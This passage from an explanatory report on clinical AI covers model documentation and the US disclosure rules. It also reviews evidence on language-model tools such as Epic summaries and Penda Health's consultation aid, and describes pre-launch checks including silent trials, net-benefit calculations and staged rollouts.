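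| Performance | AUROC of 0.74 on held-out patients | Are the risks calibrated, and how many flagged patients return? |
| Threshold | Flags the riskiest 20% of patients | How many patients is that each week? |
| Staff | Nurses can make 25 calls a week | Who gets a call if the model flags more than 25? |

The faults on this card become apparent only when a reader compares two entries. Suppose the hospital's coders finish the diagnosis codes five days after a patient goes home. The nurse has to call within 48 hours, so the model can't have the codes in time, and the AUROC of 0.74 depends on leakage. If the hospital discharges 300 such patients a week, the model flags 60, more than twice as many as the nurses can call. The hospital would have to hire more nurses or flag only the riskiest 8%, and the card has no performance figures for that threshold.

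The label also counts a patient who dies at home a week after discharge as a good result, because that patient never returns. The model may therefore learn to give a low risk to the patients who most need a call.

TRIPOD+AI would prompt a team to report most of the information on this card, including the timing of the inputs and how missing values are handled. But none of the five documents has a standard heading for how many staff are free to respond, even though the appropriate threshold depends on that number.

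### How completely do developers fill them in?

Vendors leave much of this information out. In 2022 Lu and colleagues compared the documentation for 12 of Epic's prediction models with 15 reporting guidelines. The documents for the median model covered 39% of the applicable items. In 2024 Fehr and colleagues scored the transparency of public documents for 14 AI radiology products approved for sale in Europe. The scores ranged from 6% to 61%, with a median of 29%. The two results are not directly comparable, because the European study used only public documents and a vendor may tell its customers more.

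Abdelqader and colleagues cite an analysis of AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found similarly limited information about populations, performance and possible failures. In academic research, Bennett, Johnson and colleagues (2025) note in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* that many healthcare AI studies do not justify their sample size, although TRIPOD+AI and two other sets of guidance recommend it.

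These percentages count answered items, regardless of the quality of the answers. An entry as brief as "missing values were replaced with the average" would count as complete. A developer could also score highly by answering the easy questions and skipping the one about outside testing. Low scores are still informative, because a hospital can't check an assumption that the vendor hasn't disclosed.

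### The US disclosure rule and its removal

For a short time, US law required some vendors to disclose information about their predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record systems, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 required certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to show users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises these as covering who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its validation results, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. The rule set no minimum level of performance, so a vendor could disclose that a model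 performed poorly and still comply.

In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop the AI disclosure requirement, and it finalised the change in October 2026 in a rule called HTI-5. The rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven others. It is milder than the proposal (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*), but it still removes the AI disclosures. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect on December 27, 60 days after its publication on October 28, and some parts follow on January 1, 2027. The disclosure requirement was therefore still formally in force in early December 2026, with less than a month to run.

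ONC argues that fewer requirements will reduce the burden on developers and healthcare providers, give them more flexibility and support innovation. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the expected savings as $1.55 billion. That sum covers the whole rule, most of which has nothing to do with AI, so it is a poor guide to what the disclosures cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of record systems, broadly welcomed the rule while still evaluating it, but its statement does not mention the AI disclosures. Supporters of removal could add that nobody has shown that hospitals read the disclosures or chose better tools because of them.

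Critics reply that hospitals are losing information they can't easily get elsewhere. Nonalgorithmic criticizes the federal government for no longer asking vendors to explain their models, and cites records from Medicare's own AI pilot as an example of what checking on developers can reveal. Abdelqader and colleagues, who do not discuss HTI-5, give another reason for disclosure. Vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms of service, so clinicians have to answer for tools whose workings they cannot fully see.

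Hospitals can still use their contracts to require disclosure of the 31 attributes. Large hospital systems have the bargaining power and specialists to do this, but small hospitals that buy whatever their record vendor offers usually have neither. These small hospitals probably gained the most from a rule that applied to every customer. On the available evidence, the critics have the better argument about access to information, but neither side has shown how the disclosures affected patients. HTI-5 does not change device approval, which is a separate process.

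### Can a form record what nobody noticed?

The Thai study only partly supports the objection that these documents miss the dangerous assumptions because people can write down only what they notice. Google's developers knew that the model would reject poor images, because they had designed it to. If a form had asked what happens to poor-quality images, they could have answered that the system rejects them and the clinic refers the patient. Anyone who knew rural Thailand could then have asked how many patients would be referred and how far they would have to travel.

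No standard question would have uncovered the ceiling lights or the pair of partial photographs. The nurses had no reason to think it mattered that the lights were on, and the developers, who knew that lighting mattered, didn't know what the clinics did. Filling in the form together might have helped them connect the two facts. Even that would probably not have been enough, since some effects appear only in use. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports that adding AI to a clinic led to unexpected changes in how staff scheduled and educated patients.

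Pou-Prom and colleagues compared their launch of CHARTwatch with ten principles for good practice from the US, Canadian and British regulators, and concluded that they had followed all ten. But the principles did not specifically call for running the model on live data with its scores hidden, which is how the team discovered the failing database connections. The principles also did not cover what staff should do when the system goes down. The team assessed its own work, so its claim to have followed all ten deserves some caution, but its criticism of the principles does not depend on that claim.

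Watson for Oncology shows that writing an assumption down may not be enough either. IBM was open about Memorial Sloan Kettering's role and used the hospital's name to sell the product. Buyers could read this as a mark of quality or as a warning that the advice reflected one hospital's habits. More useful documentation would have stated how many cases the doctors had invented, how many doctors had chosen the treatments, and which drugs a hospital needed to stock.

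Even a complete card goes out of date. The Toronto hospital changed its troponin test while the team was still trying out the model, so a card written at the start of that trial would have become wrong within months. Someone at the hospital has to know the card exists and update it when the laboratory changes the test.

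## Do general-purpose language models avoid these failures?

Checklists such as TRIPOD+AI are for models that predict a particular outcome. A general-purpose language model has no single outcome, and a hospital can use the same model for many jobs. Epic (2025) lists AI functions that draft replies to patients' messages and write visit notes based on conversations. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* also lists discharge summaries and Inpatient Insights, which highlights recent changes in a patient's condition. Other products comment on a clinician's diagnosis or treatment plan. Bruce's September article, *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (2026), covers a new link between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic's records.

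### Building a tool without choosing a label

A language model's developer first trains it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, then tunes it towards answers that people prefer. A hospital or software vendor gives the model a patient's notes and a prompt, which is a set of written instructions such as "summarise this stay for the patient's family doctor". Nobody has to choose a field in the health record to stand in for the target, so there is no opportunity to substitute cost for need or a billing code for sepsis.

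General-purpose language models were still trained on labels, however, namely the next piece of text and people's preferences, and neither measures whether advice is right for a patient. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the first stage, learning to predict the next piece of text, teaches a model to continue what is present but not to detect what is missing. In medicine the missing fact, such as an allergy that nobody mentioned, may matter most. A label also has to be chosen again whenever someone asks a language model to write a prediction program.

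Problem framing is still necessary. The hospital has to decide what the tool is for and, because there is no label to test its answers against, what counts as a good answer.

### Exam scores and conversations with patients

Developers have mostly answered that second question with exams and written cases, on which language models do very well. In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public judged medical scenarios. The language models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios when the researchers tested them alone. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who used the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* reports that these participants did no better than a control group without AI.

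The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which newer models have overtaken, so the 34.5% does not measure current chatbots. No repeat of the study with members of the public and 2026 models has turned up. But the gap of 60 percentage points was not mainly due to a lack of medical knowledge, since perfect knowledge would have added only five points to the models' own score. To close it, newer models would have to get the right facts from people and give them answers they can use.

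*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to decide whether to see a doctor or other provider.

Hua and colleagues tested how three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all available in July 2026, handle a vague first message. Doctors wrote four cases that sound harmless at first. In one, a patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning, and only later mentions having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection, which points to a life-threatening emergency. The researchers ran each case with and without a general instruction to ask the most urgent questions first, correct unsafe plans, recommend a suitable level of care and write a summary for a clinician.

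| Behaviour | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions about urgency in the first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in the first reply | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Corrected a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
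| Wrote a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The instruction changed the order of the conversation, but two of the three models still failed to ask the vomiting patient the decisive question. Most of the other improvements show only that the models followed the instruction, because the researchers scored the same behaviours that it called for. Each case also ran only once per model and condition, with scripted patients. In a case that opened with the words "chest hurt", all three models asked about danger signs at once, even without the instruction. This is the best evidence that framing matters, as the problem was greatest when the patient's description sounded harmless.

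An artificial test can also distort a bad result. Ramaswamy and others reported that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six frontier models on 60 of their cases in four formats, keeping the medical information the same. It concluded that the format affects how models behave, but rejected the simple claim that natural conversation fixes their performance. A hospital therefore can't rely on a high exam score or a high failure rate to predict how a model will perform with its own patients.

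### How much of the record does a summary use?

Hospitals can avoid relying on vague descriptions from patients by giving the model the health record, but the software then has to choose which parts the model sees. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a summary tool inside the record system, at a group of seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool produced 706 summaries for 445 encounters and used an average of 5.8% of the available notes.

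The researchers built a program that broke each summary into single statements and looked for hallucinations, or details the model had invented. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five more, where it matched doctors' judgments on 96.95% of 295 statements. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements, or about seven per summary.

The exact rate is uncertain. The program's judgments differed from the doctors' on nine of the 295 statements in the five summaries that doctors checked. If the program was wrong equally often in the other summaries, the true rate could be between about 9% and 15%, depending on whether it mostly flagged accurate statements or missed invented ones. Five summaries are too few to establish even that range. A single rate also gives a wrong date the same weight as an invented allergy.

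Other studies have found much lower rates, but they counted different things. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and others in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from generated notes. The clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and an omission rate of 3.45%, and they judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. At a hallucination rate of 1.47%, a 60-sentence document would have a 59% chance of containing at least one hallucination if the errors were independent.

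Yesil Science calls the use of 5.8% of notes cherry-picking. That is too harsh if IP Insights is the tool Epic advertises as Inpatient Insights, because a tool meant to highlight recent changes doesn't need ten years of notes. Hospital notes also repeat one another, so 5.8% of the notes may contain far more than 5.8% of the information. But a doctor may mistake the summary for a full history and conclude that a problem it doesn't mention never occurred.

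An older version of Epic's summary tool shows how such limits arise. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes its use at UC San Diego with the original GPT-4 from 2023. The software sent the model only three kinds of notes, and the notes and summary together had to fit within 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words. Newer models can read far more, but a vendor still decides which notes to send them. No model can report an allergy recorded in a type of note it never receives. The problem is much like infrastructure shift in a prediction model.

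Bodanki and colleagues also compared 385 pairs of summaries in which the tool had regenerated the text. The two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of pairs. Some of the differences may be legitimate if new notes arrived between the two versions. Otherwise, what a doctor learns about a patient depends partly on which version they see. A logistic regression, by contrast, always gives the same score for the same inputs.

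### Drafts that someone has to check

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to catch invented details. In the seven-hospital study, 97.8% of the clinicians surveyed found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little checking.

Clinicians may not stay this cautious during a busy shift. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot on 100 general medicine admissions. Trainee doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of the physician-written ones, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. This tendency to trust polished output and overlook its mistakes is called automation bias.

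The drafts can be as accurate as doctors' own summaries. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital and found no significant difference in correctness. Reviewers rated the doctors' versions slightly higher for completeness and the AI versions slightly higher for brevity. However, the hospital was not yet using the tool routinely, so the study did not measure how carefully doctors check the drafts after months of seeing good ones.

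The benefits for staff are also mixed. In a small pilot, Stanford University (2026) found rare errors in AI-generated discharge summaries and less burnout among the doctors who used them. Nearly a third of the doctors thought they were saving more than 15 minutes per summary, but the average measured saving was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant, according to TechTarget. Two of the ten doctors who answered the survey had higher burnout scores than before. A 90-day randomised trial of record summaries with 284 outpatient doctors began in February 2026, according to a listing on Syfrah, but no results have appeared.

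One team in Taiwan responded to hallucinations by giving its model fewer tasks. The tool drafts notes for nurses handing over patients at the end of a shift. During development, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* explains that the team tightened the prompt and had nurses confirm every note, but considered the remaining risk unacceptable. The team then displayed vital signs directly from the record and kept the model only for summarising written reports, where it seemed more reliable. This is a better safeguard than relying on nurses to catch the error, because it removes this error from the notes.

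### Assumptions that a hospital cannot inspect

The developer of a conventional prediction model can at least list the hospitals that supplied its data. The makers of commercial language models disclose little about their training data, so it is hard to know whether good results in one setting will hold in another. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a review of an aid that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to comment on clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi.

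Local doctors who reviewed 1,469 of its responses found hallucinations in 50, or 3.4%. In one, the model assumed that "FGC", which Penda's clinicians use for "fair general condition", meant "female genital circumcision". In others it misread clinical measurements, for example by flagging a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that reading is normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

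A hospital may also not know which model it is using. The OpenAI model in Hua and colleagues' test was called "chat-latest", a label that can refer to different versions over time. A hospital that tests such a service in July could be using another model in August without having changed anything. This is the reverse of the usual data shift, in which the patients change while the model stays the same. Hospitals can reduce the risk by specifying a fixed version, but they will have to test again when they replace it.

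The prompt also contains assumptions, although these are easier to examine. A later version of Penda's aid initially called for details that clinicians didn't routinely collect and tests that the clinics didn't have. Penda corrected this by rewriting instructions in plain language, whereas a conventional model might have needed new training data. Being easy to edit is also a risk, since changing a few sentences can alter a model's behaviour as much as the instruction in Hua and colleagues' experiment did.

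### The AI consultation aid in Kenya

Penda's experience is among the best evidence that a language model can help clinicians in routine care. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. In the first version of the aid, AI Consult, they had to press a button to get advice. Penda's own audit of 100 cases found no unsafe responses. The larger review found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 responses (7.8%), though the reviewers considered only 37 of them a major concern. Clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 cases. In 118 cases the aid reduced a risk present in the clinician's original notes. The reviewers found no patients who had been harmed.

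Penda then rebuilt the aid to run in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, the model checks it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, yellow alerts are optional to read, and red alerts must be acknowledged before the clinician can continue. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe a test of this version in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Penda randomly gave the aid to half of the clinicians at 15 clinics, and the study covered almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the aid rated the notes from 5,666 visits.

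| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians who could see the red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not. Penda could make this comparison because it also ran the aid for the other group, with its output hidden. Researchers who watched clinicians at work found that the system responded slowly once many people were using it. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so advice about the prescription came too late.

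Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds and adjusted the alerts to avoid unnecessary interruptions. It coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, appointed an experienced user at each clinic to help colleagues, and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the aid and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

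The later results therefore measure the aid and the coaching together. OpenAI funded the study, helped write it and selected the doctors who rated the notes. Those doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. They also judged the written record, so an aid that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings without changing the care. The reported reductions imply that the raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the aid. But among patients who answered a follow-up call, only 4.3% of those in the group without the aid said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% in the group with it. That difference could easily be due to chance.

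*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that measured patient outcomes. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the aid, which again used GPT-4o. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the aid and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the aid, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the plausible effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

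The trial rules out a large benefit over two weeks, but not a small one. Experts again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians who had the aid. Unlike the first study, the trial added no incentives to use the aid. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, experts considered 92% of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians ignored it in 23% of cases. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, while running the model cost $0.04, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the system.

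Two weeks may also be too short to show some benefits. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the aid had helped her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. An undiagnosed heart defect might not cause trouble within 14 days, so this trial could easily have missed such a benefit. One case can't show that the aid improves health on average.

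### Which older lessons carry over?

The advice about choosing labels and the usual performance measures matter less for tools that write text. A summary has no risk score to calibrate and no AUROC, so doctors have to read samples of the output and compare them with the record. This takes more of their time than scoring a prediction model, and they may disagree with each other. Automated checkers can do some of this work, provided that doctors test them on more than five summaries.

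The lessons about using earlier prediction models apply almost unchanged to general-purpose language models. Penda had to deal with slow software, excessive alerts and advice that arrived after the decision, problems that the hospitals that installed Epic's sepsis model would have recognized. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably give better advice, but better advice alone would not have made clinicians read the alerts.

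Language models can also introduce errors into the records that people use to check their output. If a doctor signs a model-written summary containing an invented diagnosis, the diagnosis becomes part of the patient's record. The next summary may repeat it, and a checker that compares that summary with the record will count it as correct.

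## Which tests before launch catch these problems?

A hospital can look for most of these failures before anyone acts on a tool's output, but no single test finds them all. It makes sense to start with checks that need only a discussion, then use stored records, and then move on to live data and patient care.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement and causal diagram | A label that doesn't fit the decision, or an alert nobody can act on | Anything the team doesn't know about |
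| Audit of when data exist | Leakage and late inputs | Shortcuts |
| Test on scores from before clinicians acted | A model that repeats clinicians' suspicions | Patients whose illness nobody recognised |
| Local validation | Wrong risks or poor ranking for the hospital's own patients | Differences between stored and live data |
| Net benefit and staffing calculations | More false alerts than the benefit justifies or the staff can handle | Whether the treatment works |
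| Silent trial | Faults in the live data feed | How clinicians respond |
| Staged rollout | Alerts that staff ignore or receive too late | A modest effect on patients' health |
| Randomised trial | A tool that doesn't help | Rare harms and later changes |

Few models reach the later tests on this list. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had published nearly 250,000 papers on new clinical prediction models by 2024. It cites other reviews that found external validation for fewer than 1% of 10,462 algorithms, and that identified 86 randomised trials and 56 models in documented use. The reviews covered different sets of models, so these figures don't give a success rate, but there is clearly less evidence at each later stage.

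### Write down the decision first

Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues (2024), in *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*, ask teams to state which decision the model will affect and for which patients, what the model will show, who will see it and when, and what that person can do. One of their own models estimates the risk that a patient with ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the colon, will need the colon removed within six months. A gastroenterologist sees the estimate during an office visit and can then refer the patient to a surgeon.

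A team should add the target and the label to this statement. In the same example, the doctors wanted help deciding whether a patient would benefit from surgery, but the model predicted whether the patient would have it. A patient's predicted risk could be high partly because local surgeons operate readily. If the team writes the target and the label side by side, it can see the difference before training a model.

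A causal diagram can also show the changes that the team expects. Butler and colleagues draw one for predicting lung cancer diagnoses, in which smoking leads to cancer and cancer leads to weight loss. If a health service starts screening more people, doctors will find some cancers earlier, before patients have lost much weight. The team would draw an arrow from screening policy to weight loss, as a warning that weight loss may become a less useful input.

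### Check when each value exists

The team then lists every input and finds out when staff enter it, when it reaches the live system, and whether anyone revises it later. Poddar and colleagues' colitis model needed a list of the drugs prescribed during the visit. The hospital's database did not have this list in time, so doctors had to type the drugs into a form. For another model, which detects when ward patients are getting worse, the team found about ten variables for blood pressure and two systems that recorded a patient's location.

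Choosing which patients to include can leak information too. *DEPLOYR*, a framework for running models inside the medical record, warns that researchers often exclude patients for reasons that become known only after the prediction. The developers of CHARTwatch, the Toronto early-warning system, left very short and very long stays out of the training data but kept them in the test data. Keeping them in the test data was right, because in live use no one can know on the first day how long a patient will stay.

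Clinicians can find other leaks by reading a list of the inputs that raise the predicted risk most. *Do no harm* (Wiens, Saria and Goldenberg, 2019) describes a model for *C. difficile* infection whose top inputs included oral vancomycin, a drug that treats the infection. Doctors had started treatment before the diagnosis was confirmed, so the model had learned from their suspicion. The developers fixed this by training only on data from at least two days before the diagnosis.

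A fixed gap is simple, but some doctors may suspect an infection three days ahead. A stricter test counts only the scores from before the first order that suggests suspicion. The AUROC of Epic's first sepsis model fell to 0.47 under such a test. Part of such a drop may reflect how little data exists at that stage.

### Why a model is never validated once and for all

Local validation means testing a model on data from the hospital that will use it. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that good results elsewhere can't replace this test, because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. A test at one hospital in one period therefore can't establish that a model is valid in general.

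One example is a model for predicting deaths among COVID-19 patients, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted. The researchers calculated that at a new site the number could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 189, and the AUROC anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. A new hospital could therefore have learned little from the averages about how well the model would work on its own patients.

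Time had a similar effect on EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, according to a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland that Van Calster and colleagues cite.

| | Start of study, 2001 | End of study, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |

Predicted risk rose as patients became older and sicker, while the death rate fell. AUROC showed no steady decline over the decade, so only a calibration check would have revealed the problem.

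AUROC can fall at a new site even when nothing is wrong with the model, because the patients there may be more alike and so harder to rank. In a test of 104 models for heart disease, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 on the developers' data to 0.64 on outside data. About a third of that fall came from the patients being more alike.

Van Calster and colleagues accept that good, consistent results from dozens of varied sites would be reassuring, even though their argument, taken literally, implies that no amount of testing is enough. Such results would still not guarantee success at the next site. Van Calster and colleagues advise testing a model locally before using it, monitoring it afterwards and updating it when necessary. They also question journals' requirement that every paper on a new model include an external validation, because researchers may report only the dataset that gave a good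 result.

As a rule of thumb, local validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. If 5% of patients have the condition, the hospital needs the records of 2,000 to 4,000 patients, or 10,000 to 20,000 if only 1% have it. Any faults in the hospital's records, including those caused by undertesting, also affect the test's results.

### Are the alerts worth having?

A hospital can use the results of the local test to calculate net benefit. In the kidney-injury example, the model gave 40 true and 95 false alerts per 1,000 patients. If clinicians would act at a risk of 10%, a false alert does one-ninth as much harm as a true alert does good, and the net benefit is 0.029. The hospital should compare this with treating all 1,000 patients, of whom 50 will fall ill, which has a net benefit of 0.050 − 0.950 × 1/9 = −0.056, and with treating no one, which has a net benefit of 0.

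The next table keeps the same alerts and changes only the threshold.

| Lowest risk at which clinicians would act | False alerts accepted for each true one | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.029 | −0.056 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.016 | −0.188 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.001 | −0.357 |

Using the model is the best of the three policies for thresholds between about 1.2% and 30%. If an alert leads to a cheap, harmless blood test, clinicians may accept a threshold of 1%, and the hospital might as well test everyone. If it leads to a risky drug, they may insist on 30%, and then the alerts do slightly more harm than good.

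Net benefit counts every true alert as a success, even if the doctor already knew the patient was at risk or has no effective treatment. It also assumes that someone answers every alert. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Epic's readmission model at Duke University, where staff could intervene for only about 25% of the patients flagged at discharge.

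Before launch, a team can estimate the effect of limited staff. Suppose that 24 of the 40 true alerts are among the 45 alerts with the highest scores, 10 are among the next 45, and 6 are among the last 45.

| Alerts that staff can answer | Net benefit, answered in random order | Net benefit, highest risk first |
|---|---|---|
| All 135 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 90 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| 45 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

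If staff have time for only a third of the alerts, answering them at random gives a third of the benefit, while answering the highest-risk ones first gives about three-quarters. Ranking works well for a daily list of patients to call, but less well for emergencies, because staff can't hold back a sepsis alert to see whether a more urgent one arrives.

Average workloads are misleading too. If alerts arrive independently at an average of five per shift, and a nurse has time for exactly five, about 18% will go unanswered, because the nurse can't save spare time from a quiet shift for a busy one. To answer 98% of the alerts, the nurse would need time for eight. A hospital can run a more realistic simulation by replaying a past year's alerts against its actual staff rota.

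### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data, but the clinicians treating the patients don't see its output. A separate team records the predictions and later compares them with what happened.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model being tested uses ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, to estimate whether the child will need surgery or the swelling will go away by itself. The first trial ran from August to December 2020 and included 523 kidney scans from 150 patients.

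| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with age and side of the body added to the model | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with images prepared as in the original data | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

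On live data the model flagged every kidney, mainly because the new images were PNG files and the original ones were JPEGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the performance. The new patients were also younger, and the affected kidneys were more often on the right, but accounting for these differences barely helped. A local validation on stored JPEG files would not have found the file format problem.

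The repaired model still flagged about half of the kidneys that did not need surgery. Kwong and colleagues also report a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup they checked, but the 100% for girls is based on only six scans of kidneys that needed surgery, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

The team ran a second silent trial on new patients because it had used the first to repair the model. If a team keeps adjusting a model during the same silent trial, the trial's data become training data, and the final result will make the model look better than it is.

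The length of a silent trial depends on its purpose. A broken image format shows up within days. If the kidney model had kept its 69% specificity, the chance that it would flag ten healthy kidneys in a row would have been less than one in 100,000, so ten such flags would be strong evidence of a fault. Measuring accuracy takes longer. A hospital with 500 suitable patients a month would need four months to see 100 cases of a condition that affects 5% of them, and 20 months if it affects 1%. Pou-Prom and colleagues planned a four-month silent trial for CHARTwatch and added six months when COVID-19 disrupted the wards.

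Silent trials vary widely in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 published between 2015 and 2025, and no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC. Far fewer checked the model's output against what clinicians found at the time, and those checks varied in thoroughness. An international project called CANAIRI is now writing guidance, and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

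Hospitals can also run language-model tools silently, with clinicians checking samples of the hidden output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that once staff can see the drafts, their edits and rejections provide further evidence. However, a doctor may leave a draft unedited either because it is correct or because they didn't read it carefully.

Even a well-run silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond, because they never see the output. Penda Health discovered only after showing clinicians its alerts that they were leaving many of the red ones unresolved.

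### Introducing the tool in stages

A staged rollout shows how staff respond while limiting the number of patients affected by a mistake. CHARTwatch started with two of the hospital's seven general medicine teams in August 2020. Over the next six weeks it reached the other teams, then the nurses and the palliative care team. Doctors and nurses reported problems as they arose, and a committee met every week to adjust the response to alerts. Six weeks is long enough to find problems such as alerts going to the wrong phone, but far too short to detect a change in deaths.

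A hospital can learn more from the same rollout by choosing at random which wards start first. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, researchers compare wards that have the tool with wards still waiting for it, and every ward eventually gets it. Wiens and colleagues recommend such trials when randomising individual patients would force staff to switch between two ways of working. Researchers can also randomise clinicians, and Penda's trials show that this can work in clinics.

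Researchers can also compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold. If the threshold is 20%, patients with risks of 19% and 21% should be very similar, but only those at 21% trigger an alert. A difference in their outcomes suggests that the alert has an effect, but this result applies only to patients near the threshold.

### Which tools have helped patients?

Some tools have shown a measured benefit after deployment. The table separates randomised comparisons, which give stronger evidence that the tool caused the result, from the others. Amusa and colleagues report the results for CONCERN, the ward warning score and the Duke alert. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports the Thai result.

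| Tool | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Randomised or stepped-wedge** | | |
| MASAI, breast screening in Sweden | Women screened with or without AI | More cancers found, with less reading work |
| CONCERN, early warning on wards | Groups with or without the system | 35.6% lower mortality |
| Sepsis alert in Thailand | Groups with or without the alert | 68% received antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% |
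| Digital early-warning score on wards | Wards before and after their start date | No change in deaths, intensive care admissions or length of stay |
| **Not randomised** | | |
| COMPOSER, sepsis alert in San Diego | Before and after launch | 9.5% of sepsis patients died, against 11.4% expected |
| TREWS, sepsis alert in five US hospitals | Alerts confirmed within three hours or later | 18.7% lower mortality with prompt confirmation |
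| Simple early-warning alert at Duke | Before and after launch | No clear change in deaths or intensive care transfers |

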